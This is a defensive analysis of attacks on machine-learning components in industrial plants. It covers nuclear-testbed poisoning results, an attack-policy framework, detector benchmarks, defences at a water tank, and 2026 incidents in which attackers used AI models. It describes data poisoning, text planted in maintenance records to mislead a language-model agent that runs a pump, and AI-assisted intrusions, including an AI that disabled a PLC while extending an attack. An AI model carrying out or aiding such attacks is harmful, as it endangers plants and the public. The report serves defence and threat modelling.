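Spirito, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Attack and Defense Use Cases for Autonomous and Remote Operations*, described a hypothetical system in which instruments write their readings to a database. A learned classifier reads the database to detect events, and other programs predict what will happen, choose a strategy and send commands. If an attacker altered data before they reached the classifier, the system could choose a strategy that triggered a safety event, even though every command was genuine. Spirito, Gomez and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics*, reported that their teams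 at Georgia Tech and Idaho State University, working from six attack scenarios, had each succeeded in attacking a learned model. They wrote that plants would need to update their risk plans to cover attacks on data science.

*Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense* (Spirito and Lamb, 2023) reports a test with real control hardware. The testbed connected a simulator of a pressurised water reactor to a physical PLC, a learned control system, a database of training records and an attacker's computer. *Cyber-resilience of machine learning-based digital twins for reactor autonomous control systems* (Yockey, 2023), a thesis on the same research, also used a second, entirely virtual testbed.

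Three learned models did most of the work:

- A malfunction detector checked whether 70 plant variables fitted their normal pattern.
- A classifier judged whether a component was in a steady state or changing.
- A forecaster predicted seven variables for one of the steam generators, which use the reactor's heat to boil water.

The design also had a fourth part to select a strategy, but the researchers left it out because they could infer control actions from the other models' outputs. They built the three models twice, once by hand and once with AutoML, software that chooses and tunes models automatically.

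The attacker was an insider from an outside company who knew the system's full design and could connect a computer to the control network while the reactor was shut down for maintenance. This is a strong assumption, but maintenance shutdowns do bring in contractors, and Spirito and Lamb point out that the attacker could disguise the work as routine retraining. The attacks targeted the training data, the live data and the models themselves. Combining these three targets with three models and two versions gave 18 attacks.

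In the attack on training data, the attacker replaced the records of one variable, the feedwater flow into the steam generator, with its highest recorded value. Spirito and Lamb call this a trojan, but it had no trigger, so it was ordinary poisoning and not a backdoor. After retraining, the malfunction detector and the classifier worked almost as before, while the forecaster's errors on live data grew enormously:

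| Forecaster | Reactor power | Mean error before | Mean error after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | Changing | 0.1992 | 5.0167 | 25 times |
| AutoML | Steady | 0.0166 | 3.2476 | 196 times |
| AutoML | Changing | 0.0138 | 7.1770 | 520 times |

Spirito and Lamb give no units for these errors, so the increases are more informative than the values. The same altered records pushed the two forecasters in opposite directions. The one built by hand predicted too little flow, which could lead the control system to add too much water. The AutoML version predicted too much, by 210 kg a second, which could lead the control system to add too little and let the steam generator dry out. An attacker who wanted a specific one of these results would have had to test the attack first on a copy of the model in use.

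The most useful result for a joint threat model is that the malfunction detector raised no alarm. The attacker did not have to interfere with it, because it checks whether the plant's readings are normal, and they were. It did not check the forecaster, so an analyst who counted it as a safeguard against bad forecasts would have been wrong even without a common-cause compromise.

The attack alone would still not have caused an accident. Spirito and Lamb expect relief valves and water injection systems to compensate, and a second steam generator could take over some of the work. Serious damage would require separate attacks on the safety systems. Spirito and Lamb consider a shutdown and an investigation the most plausible outcome. Because part of the control system was missing, the effects on the water supply were inferred from the forecasts rather than observed.

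In the attack on live data, the attacker sent the control system a false position for a feedwater valve, which could make it order an unnecessary emergency shutdown. Altering the models directly had much less effect, partly because the next retraining overwrote the changes.

Spirito and Lamb rated each attack as low, medium or high for likelihood and impact. They found that attacks on live data were a high risk for both the hand-built and AutoML models, while attacks on training data were a high risk only for the hand-built ones. The second rating is surprising, because attacks on training data harmed the AutoML forecaster more. Their explanation is that with AutoML the safety systems would shut the reactor down before any damage. The journal version, *Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems*, concludes that neither way of building models is inherently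 more secure. One pair of systems is weak evidence for such a general conclusion, though the results don't contradict it.

Rating each kind of attack separately overlooks the links between them. The insider could reach all three targets through the same connection to the control network, so the three likelihoods are not independent. The low rating for attacks on models also depends on being able to undo them by retraining, which would not work if the attacker had also poisoned the training data.

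Spirito and Lamb recommend protecting live data first, training data next and models last. They advise plants to keep offline backups of models and training data, require multi-factor authentication on systems that manage live or training data, check the data used for retraining and monitor the models' outputs. In a symposium presentation, Yockey (2023) also suggests comparing the saved model files from one training session to the next. This would work well against the attack on the forecaster if engineers compared the models' predictions on a fixed set of trusted records. Comparing only the files would reveal little, because every retraining changes them.

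### Attack policies for systems of several models

The nuclear researchers attacked one model at a time. A patient attacker might attack a series of models, choosing each step based on how the system responded to the last. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, November 2026) presents a framework for this, which the researchers describe as work in progress.

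The framework treats the system as a state machine, which is a list of states and the actions that lead from one to another. The example is a self-driving car with states such as stopped, accelerating, lane keeping and parking. In each state, the car uses certain learned models to choose its next action. The attacker picks an action and tries to fool those models so that the car takes it. An attack policy specifies which action the attacker picks in each state.

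Let α(s, a) be the probability that the attacker can force action a in state s, and let P(b | s) be the probability that the system would choose action b without interference. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ while the attacker aims for action a is then

α(s, a) × [a leads to s′] + (1 − α(s, a)) × Σ P(b | s) × [b leads to s′]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all the actions available in state s. The first term represents a successful attack, and the second represents a failed one, after which the system carries on as usual. The attacker receives a reward for reaching a target state, and a discount factor makes earlier arrival worth more. This is a Markov decision process, the kind of problem reinforcement learning addresses, and standard methods can find the best policy if the probabilities are known.

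The problem reduces to an ordinary attack on one model if a single action is enough to reach the target. If the attacker can force any action, the best policy is the shortest path through the state machine. The framework is useful between these two familiar cases, when the attacker has some influence but not full control.

Its main finding is that the best attack in one state can depend on models that the system uses only in other states. A small example at the tank shows why. Suppose the attacker wants the tank to overfill without anyone noticing and can begin in two ways, each of which works half the time:

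- A false level makes the controller overfill the tank. The attacker must then fool the detector, which works 20% of the time.
- False alarms persuade the operators to take manual control. The attacker must then fool them through their display, which works 30% of the time.

If the second step fails, the tank returns to normal and the attacker starts again. Getting through the first step and trying the second takes three attempts on average, two for the first step and one for the second. The attack therefore takes an average of 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 attempts with the false level and 3 ÷ 0.3 = 10 with the false alarms, so the alarms are the better start. If the attacker takes over the gateway and can fool the detector 80% of the time, the false level needs an average of 3.75 attempts and becomes the better start. The detector thus affects the attacker's best first move, even though the controller takes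 no input from it.

An analyst who ranked the tank's models by how easily each could be fooled would miss this. But the framework also has difficulty with common-cause compromise. Its success probabilities depend only on the system's current state, so it doesn't account for how taking over the gateway makes the attacker's next step more likely to succeed. This is why the 20% in the tank example had to be changed to 80% by hand. An analyst could instead split each state in two, one with the gateway intact and one with it compromised, but the number of states would double with every component treated this way. Poisoning is also awkward to include because it changes the probabilities, perhaps months before the attack.

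Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework simplifies in several other ways. It assumes that the attacker knows the whole state machine, that the chance of success in a state does not depend on the particular input the models receive, and that a failed attack never produces a third action that neither side intended. They have not yet worked out how to defend a system, although they suggest that designers might change the state machine as well as strengthen individual models. The paper contains examples but no experiments on a working system, so the framework helps people reason about sequences of attacks but does not yet show that anyone can carry them out.

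### A plant whose model only gives advice

The tank example favours the idea that the three kinds of attack converge, because its model sits inside the control loop. Many plants use AI more cautiously.

Suppose the utility replaces the learned controller with a fixed rule that fills the tank to a set level. A vendor's model runs off site on the vendor's computers and receives the tank's readings through a one-way link. Each morning it emails the operators a recommended level for the day, and they decide whether to follow it.

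In this arrangement, false readings and false training data still meet, because the same export supplies the model's daily input and the records for its next retraining, but commands are now separate. An intruder at the vendor could alter the records, the model and the advice, but could reach the pump only through a person. The vendor's part of the threat model could rely almost entirely on ATLAS and the plant's part on ATT&CK for ICS, with the two joined only at the export and the morning email. A plant like this therefore has much less reason to build a detailed joint model.

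The operators' judgement is a safeguard against an intrusion at the vendor. If the email recommended 3.7 m on an ordinary day, they could see on their display that demand was normal and ignore it. Their judgement protects the plant much less if the attacker is in its gateway. An attacker who overstated the outflow there would lead the model to recommend a fuller tank, and the operators would see the same high demand on their display. If each intrusion had a probability of 0.1, and the operators accepted bad advice 20% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second, the probability of an intrusion in which they accepted bad advice would be 0.02 in the first case and 0.08 in the second. These numbers are again only illustrations, but a human check can fail for the same reason as a detector when both rely on one source of readings.

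Moving the model off-site also creates a different kind of common cause. After a single intrusion, a vendor that advises 50 water utilities could send bad advice to all of them. Even if each utility correctly judges its own risk to be small, a regional authority that counts on neighbouring utilities to help each other would underestimate the risk to the region.

All of this assumes that the link is one-way. MITRE's category of data gateways includes "industrial edge" devices, and these may have a mobile connection that bypasses the plant's normal network. Some only send data out to a vendor or a cloud service, but others also allow access from outside. If the vendor can log in through such a device to maintain it, an intruder at the vendor may be able to reach the control network, so the threat model must again cover commands as well as readings and training data.

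## Telling attacks from faults and choosing defences

The operators' display shows the tank at 3.3 m with the pump off, although the controller should have stopped filling at 3.0 m. The level sensor may have failed, or a worn inlet valve may be letting water in. An attacker may also have sent a false level report, ordered the pump to run or corrupted the controller's model. All five causes can produce the same reading, but each needs a different repair.

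### Evidence for each explanation

To narrow down the cause, the operators can measure the water level with a dipstick, read the sensor's own display, and compare the pump's running times with the controller's log of commands. They can also run the logged inputs through a trusted older version of the model.

| Explanation | Dipstick | Sensor's own display | Pump times and controller's log | Older model, same inputs |
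|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed sensor | 3.0 m | 3.3 m | Match | Gives the same orders |
| False level report | 3.0 m | 3.0 m | Match | Gives the same orders |
| Worn inlet valve | 3.3 m | 3.3 m | Match, but water flows in with the pump off | Gives the same orders |
| Unauthorised command | 3.3 m | 3.3 m | Pump ran without an order from the controller | Gives the same orders |
| Corrupted model | 3.3 m | 3.3 m | Match | Stops the pump at 3.0 m |

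These checks locate the problem but do not show whether anyone caused it deliberately. A tampered sensor gives the same results as a failed one, so a technician has to inspect it and find out who had access. A model retrained on records from a drifting meter can also behave just like a poisoned one, and investigators need a history of who changed which records to tell them apart.

The logs are useful only if the intruder could not alter them. The dipstick reading is the safest evidence because it doesn't depend on the network. CISA advises plants to train staff to check a model's output against other sensors and their own senses. CISA also recommends logging the inputs and outputs of AI components, and giving the AI its own identity in the logs so that investigators can tell its decisions from those of people and other machines.

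### Whether physics can separate a fault from an attack

Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025), of Argonne National Laboratory in the US, propose a more systematic diagnosis in *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems*. They check whether the readings obey physical laws and change smoothly, and whether the controls respond as programmed. When a component breaks, related readings change together, suddenly but in keeping with physical laws. Wear has the same effect gradually. In an attack, the readings conflict with physical laws and sometimes with the control logic.

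This would work well for the worn valve, because the metered inflow explains the rise in level. It would not distinguish the failed sensor from the false report, because in both cases the reported level is 30 cm above the level calculated from the flows.

To tell an attack from a fault, the Argonne team would check the controller's response, because a controller acts on a faulty reading as if it were correct. In their example of an attack, they added 5°C to a temperature reading, which took it above a heater's 250°C set point, and the heater stayed on. But they had altered recorded data, so the real controller never received the false temperature. If an attacker's false reading had reached the controller, the heater would have responded as it does to a fault. The check can therefore show where a false value entered the system, but not whether someone put it there deliberately.

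Physical checks also depend on having enough sensors. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* cites an audit of the SWaT testbed in which rules derived from plant records flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 attacks. Those they missed included attacks on parts of the plant without meters and changes small enough to pass for noise.

### Mapping plant data to ATT&CK with a digital twin

Once analysts suspect an attack, they may want to know which technique the attacker used. *Digital Twin-Assisted Mapping of ICS Telemetry to ATT&CK for ICS* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to identify the technique automatically. The method uses a digital twin, which is a model of a plant that software updates to match the plant's telemetry. The twin records each component's normal range, role and connections to other equipment.

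When a reading changes abnormally, the software describes the change in words and retrieves the eight techniques from ATT&CK for ICS most similar to that description. A language model, GPT-5-mini, then picks a technique or none. The researchers counted a result as correct only if it identified the right technique, equipment, stage of the process and time. They compared the full method with a version that lacked the twin's information about how the equipment is connected and controlled.

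| Dataset | Attacker actions to find | Found without twin context | False findings | Found with twin context | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 10 | 7 | 119 | 7 | 66 |
| BATADAL | 6 | 4 | 120 | 3 | 146 |
| WADI | 8 | 3 | 215 | 3 | 226 |

On SWaT, the twin's context cut false findings by almost half. In two further runs it cut them by 28% and 30%, though the number of actions found varied between five and seven. The differences between the two versions were not statistically significant, and the advantage disappeared on the other two datasets. Even in the best case, analysts would have had to reject more than nine false findings for each correct one.

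On WADI, the method found three actions, all of them false reports, and missed all four false commands. A false report appears in the historian as a strange value, but a record that a valve opened does not show who ordered it. For the same reason, Kampourakis and colleagues left false commands out of the SWaT count when the data contained no trace of the command itself.

The software also tried to link its findings into a sequence of attack steps. Given 25 pairs with no documented link, it connected 13, nearly always because the equipment was related. An analyst who uses a shared model of the plant to link attack techniques could make the same mistake, since attacks on two tanks connected by a pipe did not necessarily lead from one to the other.

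Every scenario in the study was an attack, so the results do not show how often the method would misclassify a fault, such as a worn valve, as an attack. The study also used only ATT&CK for ICS, which has no entry for a corrupted model.

### Argonne's tests of four detectors

The Argonne team also tested how well detectors flag altered readings in the first place. Their data came from a test loop that circulates liquid sodium, the coolant in some advanced reactors, but contains no nuclear fuel. They trained four detectors on 30 days of normal operation, using 214 of the loop's nearly 12,000 sensors and settings. They then altered copies of the recordings to imitate 12 kinds of attack at five levels of severity. Including a few baseline tests, they did 243 runs.

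The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector rates an altered record as more suspicious than a normal one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Detector | What it looks for | Mean AUC | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change-point detector | Sudden changes in a sensor's statistics | 0.785 | 0.219 | 1.000 |
| LSTM network | Readings that differ from its forecast | 0.636 | 0.568 | 0.823 |
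| Dependency detector | Broken relationships between sensors | 0.621 | 0.000 | 0.823 |
| Autoencoder | Readings it cannot reproduce | 0.580 | 0.091 | 0.920 |

The change-point detector performed best in 10 of the 12 scenarios but sometimes did worse than guessing when the attack rounded the readings and added noise. Rounded values change less often, so the altered data looked steadier than the real data. More severe attacks were often no easier to detect, which Blakely and colleagues attribute partly to the way they scaled the severity.

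They describe the scores as a lower bound because they did little tuning. Their publications are also inconsistent. The conference version, *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives the same four averages but reports 15 scenarios and 300 experiments. It also describes an attack with an AUC of 0.739 as the most detectable, although it reports 0.903 for another. The ranking of the detectors is probably more reliable than the exact scores.

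An AUC is also a poor guide to everyday performance, because it covers every possible alarm threshold, including those that would flood the control room with false alarms. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) instead uses a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds would raise about three false alarms a day, or 1,050 a year. Even if attackers struck ten times a year, staff would face about 105 false alarms for each attack.

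This October 2026 study compared 11 detectors on a sodium test loop and a simulated chemical plant. The table gives the share of altered readings flagged by the best detector of each type, for the seven disturbances that could run on both systems. The disturbances stayed within each sensor's permitted range, so a simple limit alarm would have missed them.

| Disturbance | Statistical methods, real plant | Statistical methods, simulator | Neural networks, real plant | Neural networks, simulator |
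|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Small changes that imitate an operator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Related readings shifted together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Lost precision and added noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Replayed readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sensor drift and dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

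Blakely (2026) predicted in an April presentation, *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, that detectors, however well tuned, would miss disturbances in which each reading is acceptable on its own. On the real plant, the neural networks did miss most of these disturbances. The older statistical methods did much better, but three of the four were not in the April plan.

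The table overstates how well both types of detector perform, because it shows the best detector for each disturbance separately. A plant would have to run several detectors to match these results, and would get more false alarms. The tests also covered a period that was in the training data, so they do not show how well the detectors would perform as the plant changed. Still, the neural networks' poor results on the real plant are a good reason not to buy a detector based on simulator scores.

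### Eight defences at the tank

Because detection and diagnosis are this unreliable, it makes sense to choose defences mainly by the attack routes they cut. An attacker who wants to overfill the tank could have six routes: a forged level report, a tampered sensor, a forged command, altered historian records, an altered model file, or text planted in a maintenance record to mislead a language-model agent that can run the pump. In the table, a defence cuts a route if it keeps the water from rising much above 3.0 m.

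| Defence | Routes it cuts | Number | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message authentication | Forged report, forged command | 2 | Fails if the attacker has a valid key |
| Network separation | Forged report, forged command, altered records, altered model file | 4 | Works only if the attacker starts outside, for example in the offices |
| One-way data export | Forged report, forged command | 2 | Works only against attackers who would enter through the export link |
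| Signed and versioned training data | Altered records | 1 | A false reading gets a valid signature if it was false when recorded |
| Second level sensor on its own wire, with the pump stopping if the two disagree | Forged report, tampered sensor | 2 | An attacker may reach both sensors |
| Hard limit at the pump, which will not run at a reported 3.0 m or more | Forged command, altered records, altered model file, planted text | 4 | Relies on the reported level |
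| Human approval of the controller's and agent's orders | Altered records, altered model file, planted text | 3 | Operators may approve without checking |
| Reversion to a fixed rule, with the model and agent switched off | Altered records, altered model file, planted text | 3 | Someone has to notice the problem first |

If the hard limit at the pump used the second sensor's reading, the two together would block all six routes, unless the attacker could also falsify that reading. This combination is a better investment at the tank than another learned detector, because it would work even if nobody noticed the attack.

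The counts are only a rough guide because the routes are not equally likely. Tampering with a sensor requires a visit to the tank, while forging a command may not. Defences that block the same routes can also fail together. For example, message authentication and network separation both fail against an intruder who has taken over the sensor gateway and its keys.

Some defences that block few routes are valuable for other reasons. Versioned training data would let engineers find the last sound set of records and retrain from it, which no other measure in the table offers. Signing the model file as well would let them detect changes made after its release.

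Human approval works better for infrequent decisions. An operator could sensibly approve a new set point once a day, but not a pump setting every minute. Frequent requests also tempt people to approve everything, as the engineer did in one of the prompt-injection demonstrations.

### What the December 2025 guidance recommends

CISA and its partner agencies recommend most of these measures. They advise plants to consider first whether established technology would be enough, as it probably would be at the tank. If a plant uses AI, they want it to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, set safe operating bounds, and decide in advance when to switch back to conventional or manual control. They also suggest contracts that let the operator disable AI features, and emergency procedures that cover AI failures.

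The guidance is firmest about language models. It advises keeping them out of safety decisions but allows them in work such as maintenance planning. At the tank, an agent could propose a filling schedule but should not control the hard limit or the float switch. The later NRT-Bench attacks on a simulated nuclear plant support this caution.

The guidance is voluntary, and it doesn't rank the measures or estimate how much each reduces risk. It relies on operators to catch the AI's errors and take over from it, but also warns that operators who depend on the AI may lose their manual skills. A utility that plans to fall back on manual control therefore needs to practise it regularly.

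### Triton and the limits of a safety system

Some engineers argue that attacks on a model are harmless if an independent safety system backs it up. The float switch supports this view because it stops the pump at 3.8 m whatever the model does.

The 2017 Triton attack shows that a safety system can itself be a target. In August of that year, Schneider Electric Triconex safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia unexpectedly shut down part of the process. Investigators found malware designed to reprogram the controllers. The intruders had reached the safety system's engineering workstation, and someone had left the controllers' key switches in the position that allows reprogramming. The shutdown happened because the redundant processors in a controller failed a check on their program code.

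Triton involved no learned model. The plant shut down safely, so in one sense the safety system worked, but it was not independent of the network. If the intruders had disabled it unnoticed, a separate attack on the process could have caused a disaster. The Argonne tests do not address this danger because they rest on the assumption that attackers cannot bypass the safety system. The float switch is much harder to attack remotely because it has no program, although someone could still jam it by hand.

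A safety system also prevents only the harms its designers chose to guard against. Suppose a poisoned model keeps the pump off while consumers draw 1 cm of water a minute. A tank filled to 3.0 m is empty after five hours, and the float switch never moves. A similar switch at the bottom would not solve this, because stopping the pump prevents an overflow but makes a shortage worse. The utility would need a second source of water or an independent way to start the pump.

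An independent safety system is the best protection against the specific accidents it covers, but it does not make attacks on models harmless. An attacker who wants to cause an outage might trigger the safety system on purpose. Shutting down a refinery or a reactor is safer than letting it run out of control, but it can still be very expensive.

### Why adversarial training is not enough

At the tank, adversarial training on altered inputs could help against the forged report, the tampered sensor and, in a language model, the planted text. It would not help against a forged command, which never passes through the model, or an altered model file, which can replace everything the model learned. If the historian's records are false, adversarial training will use false data.

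Even against false readings, training has a basic limit. Suppose the water is at 3.4 m, but an attacker makes every reading match those of a normal morning at 2.9 m. The model receives the same numbers as on that morning, so it outputs the same pump setting. If engineers trained it to stop the pump in this case, it would also do so on normal mornings. This may be why none of the detectors in Blakely's table flagged replayed readings, which had been genuine when the plant recorded them. A second sensor could expose the attack by adding information the model lacks.

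Adversarial training works better when false readings differ from normal ones, but the gains can be small, as Pasikhani and colleagues found when the attacker knew the detectors fully. Engineers must also guess which changes an attacker will make, because a model trained to resist tiny changes to every input might not resist larger changes to a few. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) studies attacks on learned models of reactor cooling that alter at most 10 of 102 inputs and keep each altered value within one standard deviation of its average. A common check for unusual inputs measures each input's distance from its average in standard deviations, then adds up the squares. The total would normally be about 102 if the inputs were independent, and the ten altered inputs can contribute at most 10, so the check would probably miss them.

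A mathematical guarantee would be stronger than adversarial training, but these are rare for industrial detectors. The literature review in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* found only one, based on how closely two series of readings align in time, not on a physical law. Until better guarantees exist, adversarial training is worth adding to a model that reads exposed data, but the hard limit and the second sensor should come first.

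## How likely combined attacks are

Nearly all the evidence that attackers can fool a plant's learned models comes from simulations, recorded data and testbeds. A sceptic could argue that most plants should therefore ignore the threat for now. The sceptic could add that recorded attacks on industrial systems mostly use exposed devices and weak credentials, and that an intruder who can send commands has no need to fool a model. On this view, scarce money and skilled staff should go to basic security, such as taking controllers off the internet and changing default passwords.

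Benny Czarny, chief executive of the security company OPSWAT, took a similar view when US agencies warned in August 2026 about attackers who use AI. He agreed in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) that AI makes industrial attacks easier, but said the real lesson was to "stop giving attackers a path to the critical system in the first place".

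### What attackers did to water utilities in 2026

Recent attacks on American water utilities fit the first premise well. In April 2026 the FBI and six other US government bodies issued *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a warning about attacks on internet-connected controllers. In late July Minnesota reported a coordinated attack on more than 30 of its water systems, according to the security company Forescout. The FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then announced that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. By 10 August the count had reached at least 12 states, according to Cyware's *Coordinated Attacks on U.S. Water Systems* (2026).

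SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA counted more than 100 exposed water-sector systems that attackers had targeted in July. Although the headline refers to utilities, the count is of systems, and attackers may not have disrupted all of them. Attackers most often got in through a PLC connected directly to a cellular modem.

The intruders used simple methods, such as changing network addresses and passwords, and some operators could no longer monitor or control their equipment. The news site TechInformed mentions pressure loss and flooding among the effects. Forescout found no confirmation that the attackers had exploited any software flaw, and Cyware explains that they didn't need one, because anyone could reach the controllers from the internet and the controllers' protocols do not verify who is sending commands. MITRE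 added campaigns against US water utilities to ATT&CK in October 2026, probably including these attacks.

The first premise therefore describes the attacks that utilities notice most often fairly well, but it is less accurate for the most sophisticated ones. Stuxnet, Industroyer and Triton all used malware built for particular industrial equipment, so a refinery or grid operator cannot assume that its attackers will behave like those who locked small utilities out of their PLCs. Obvious attacks are also more likely to be recorded, because operators who lose control of a pump know within minutes that something is wrong, but they might mistake a slow change in a model's behaviour for drift.

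Even the well-known attacks are poorly documented. *An Evidence-Driven Analysis of Threat Information Sharing Challenges for Industrial Control Systems* (2025) examines 196 examples of attackers' methods from 22 families of industrial malware in ATT&CK for ICS. The researchers used a language model to extract 361 "observables", traces such as file names or commands that could reveal an attack, and corrected 103 of them by hand. Only 87 of the 361 came with enough detail for a plant to build a detection rule.

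This analysis measures the quality of reporting, not how attackers got in, so it doesn't support the sceptic's first premise. It also covers only malware, which leaves out intruders who log in with a default password and use ordinary engineering software. It did find that historian logs were the third most common place to look for the traces, with 50 of the 361. An intruder who alters a historian can therefore damage the evidence of an attack as well as the next model trained on its data.

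### The missing case of an attacked model

None of these accounts describes a confirmed attack on a learned model inside an industrial control system, and ATT&CK for ICS has no technique for one. A public case may still exist, but these sources give analysts no confirmed case from which to estimate how often such attacks happen. Analysts should state this in the threat model.

The record is also too small to show that such attacks are rare. ATT&CK for ICS draws on 10 campaigns. Suppose that none of them involved an attack on a learned model. If a share q of all industrial campaigns did involve one, the probability of finding none in a sample of n would be

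(1 − q)ⁿ

With n = 10, this probability stays above 5% until q reaches about 26%. Ten campaigns without a case are therefore compatible with any value of q from zero to about 26%.

Even that favours the sceptic too much, because attackers can only fool a model where there is one. If just two of the ten campaigns hit plants with a learned model, then n = 2, and q could be as high as 78% among such plants. These limits are rough because the catalogued campaigns are not a random sample, but they show why the absence of combined attacks at plants without AI is little reassurance for a plant that has it. For example, the FBI had seen the July activity only on two series of Rockwell PLCs, and few of the small utilities that used them are likely to have had learned controllers.

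None of this is evidence that attacks on models are common, but it means that their likelihood has to be estimated from other information, mainly what attackers would need and what they would gain.

### Attackers who use AI

Much of the recent alarm about AI and industrial security concerns attackers who use AI rather than attacks on AI. In August 2026 the US National Security Agency and four other agencies published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. It reported that attackers were using AI to write scripts against exposed or poorly protected Siemens controllers in the US, and disguising the scripts as legitimate monitoring software. The targets included safety controllers.

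The agencies judged that the attackers were probably carrying out reconnaissance and preparing for later disruption. The advisory describes physical effects only as possible consequences. Its main remedies would have been familiar before anyone used AI in this way: listing the controllers, disconnecting them from the internet, installing patches, tightening access and watching for unusual activity. The agencies classified the attackers' methods with ATT&CK for ICS and ATT&CK for Enterprise, and placed the use of AI under an Enterprise technique for obtaining tools. They did not need ATLAS because the scripts did not target a model.

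An earlier intrusion in Mexico shows how AI can supply knowledge that an attacker lacks. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used commercial AI to break into 11 government organisations and a municipal water utility, according to *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* by Dragos, an industrial security company. Dragos found that the AI had identified the utility's control environment without any prompting about industrial systems. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, according to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*.

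The attacker had shown no expertise in industrial systems but found a possible path to them within hours of entering the office network, according to *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, a bulletin from WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body. VPN Central's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems* reports that Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached the control systems.

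Two tests from 2026 give a better idea of the cost. Forescout tested whether AI could adapt an attack on one PLC to a similar PLC. The team started with a working attack on the first PLC, a copy of the second PLC's software and the second PLC itself. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, but only with a researcher correcting its mistakes and steering it away from dead ends. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model fees. That figure excludes the earlier stages and the researcher's time.

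When the team tried to extend the attack, the AI permanently disabled the PLC. In a real plant, the same mistake would probably have alerted the operators. Forescout accepts that the researcher might have done the original job faster and more cheaply without AI, but expects the need for expert help to fall.

The consulting firm Booz Allen got much quicker results in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and took just over 16 minutes to get from a compromised point at the edge of the network to the control network. Different tasks may explain much of the gap, since Forescout's AI had to take over a closed device at a low level, while Booz Allen's had to find its way through unfamiliar systems and move equipment.

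Both tests measure what attackers can do with AI, and neither is evidence that anyone attacks the models in a plant. AI could still make combined attacks more likely by helping attackers gain the detailed knowledge of the plant that these attacks need. Suppose an intruder at the water tank needs two days to learn how to command the pump, but 20 days to copy records, train a substitute controller and find a misleading level. If AI cuts both tasks by 90%, they take 0.2 days and two days. The direct command is still ten times quicker, so an attacker who just wants an overflow will choose it. But an attacker with a reason to fool the model might well spend two days on it, even if 20 days would have been too long.

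Rehearsal is also cheaper against a model. Forescout's AI destroyed the PLC it practised on, whereas mistakes on a substitute model break nothing.

### When fooling a model is worth the trouble

The sceptic's second premise holds for an attacker who can send commands and wants quick, visible damage. Such an attacker has no reason to spend days preparing a misleading sensor reading if a forged command will start the pump now. The premise fails when the attacker wants to stay hidden, wants the damage to come later, or cannot send commands.

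Staying hidden has the clearest precedent. The attackers behind Stuxnet replayed normal readings even though they already controlled the centrifuges. Cyware reports that intruders in the 2026 water attacks also tampered quietly with some control programs and falsified values on operators' screens. If that account is right, even attackers with simple methods made the effort to deceive people after gaining control.

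At the tank, a false level reading would leave the controller's log consistent with what the pump did, so the operators might spend days looking for a mechanical fault. However, an attacker can often achieve this without studying the model, by replaying old readings or sending a false level that would also fool a fixed rule. An attacker's wish to stay hidden is therefore a good reason to protect sensor readings, but a weaker reason to expect attackers who specialise in machine learning.

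Delay would suit an attacker preparing for a future crisis, as the agencies suspect in the Siemens case. Poisoned historian records could still do harm after the intruder had lost access. But the attacker can't choose when engineers retrain the model and, as in the nuclear tests, may not get the result they planned. A conventional backdoor in a workstation would usually be easier to control, although defenders are more likely to look for one.

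The second premise does not apply to people who can influence a model's data but cannot issue commands. At the tank, they might include a contractor who services the level sensor, a company that labels training records, or anyone who can add a note to the maintenance system that an AI agent reads. None of them could order the pump to run, so they could affect it only by misleading the model.

These routes become relatively more important as a plant improves its basic security. Once the utility has separated its networks, an attacker who starts outside can overfill the tank only by tampering with a sensor or planting text, both of which mislead the controller or the agent. A utility therefore has good reason to look at its models next if it has finished the sceptic's list, but not if it still has a PLC on a public cellular connection.

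### Which plants should act first

The value of a joint threat model depends on what a model can do at the plant and who can reach its data.

| Plant | What an attacker gains by fooling a model | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed PLCs, no learned model | Nothing | Basic security only |
| Model that only advises | Bad advice, which staff may reject | Basic security, then independent readings for the staff |
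| Learned detector on a process where slow damage is costly | Time before anyone notices | Add checks that use other instruments |
| Learned controller with protected commands but exposed sensors or training data | Influence over the process without command access | Build a joint threat model; add a hard limit and a second sensor |
| Language-model agent that can write to equipment | Influence over the process through text | Remove the permission or limit it strictly |

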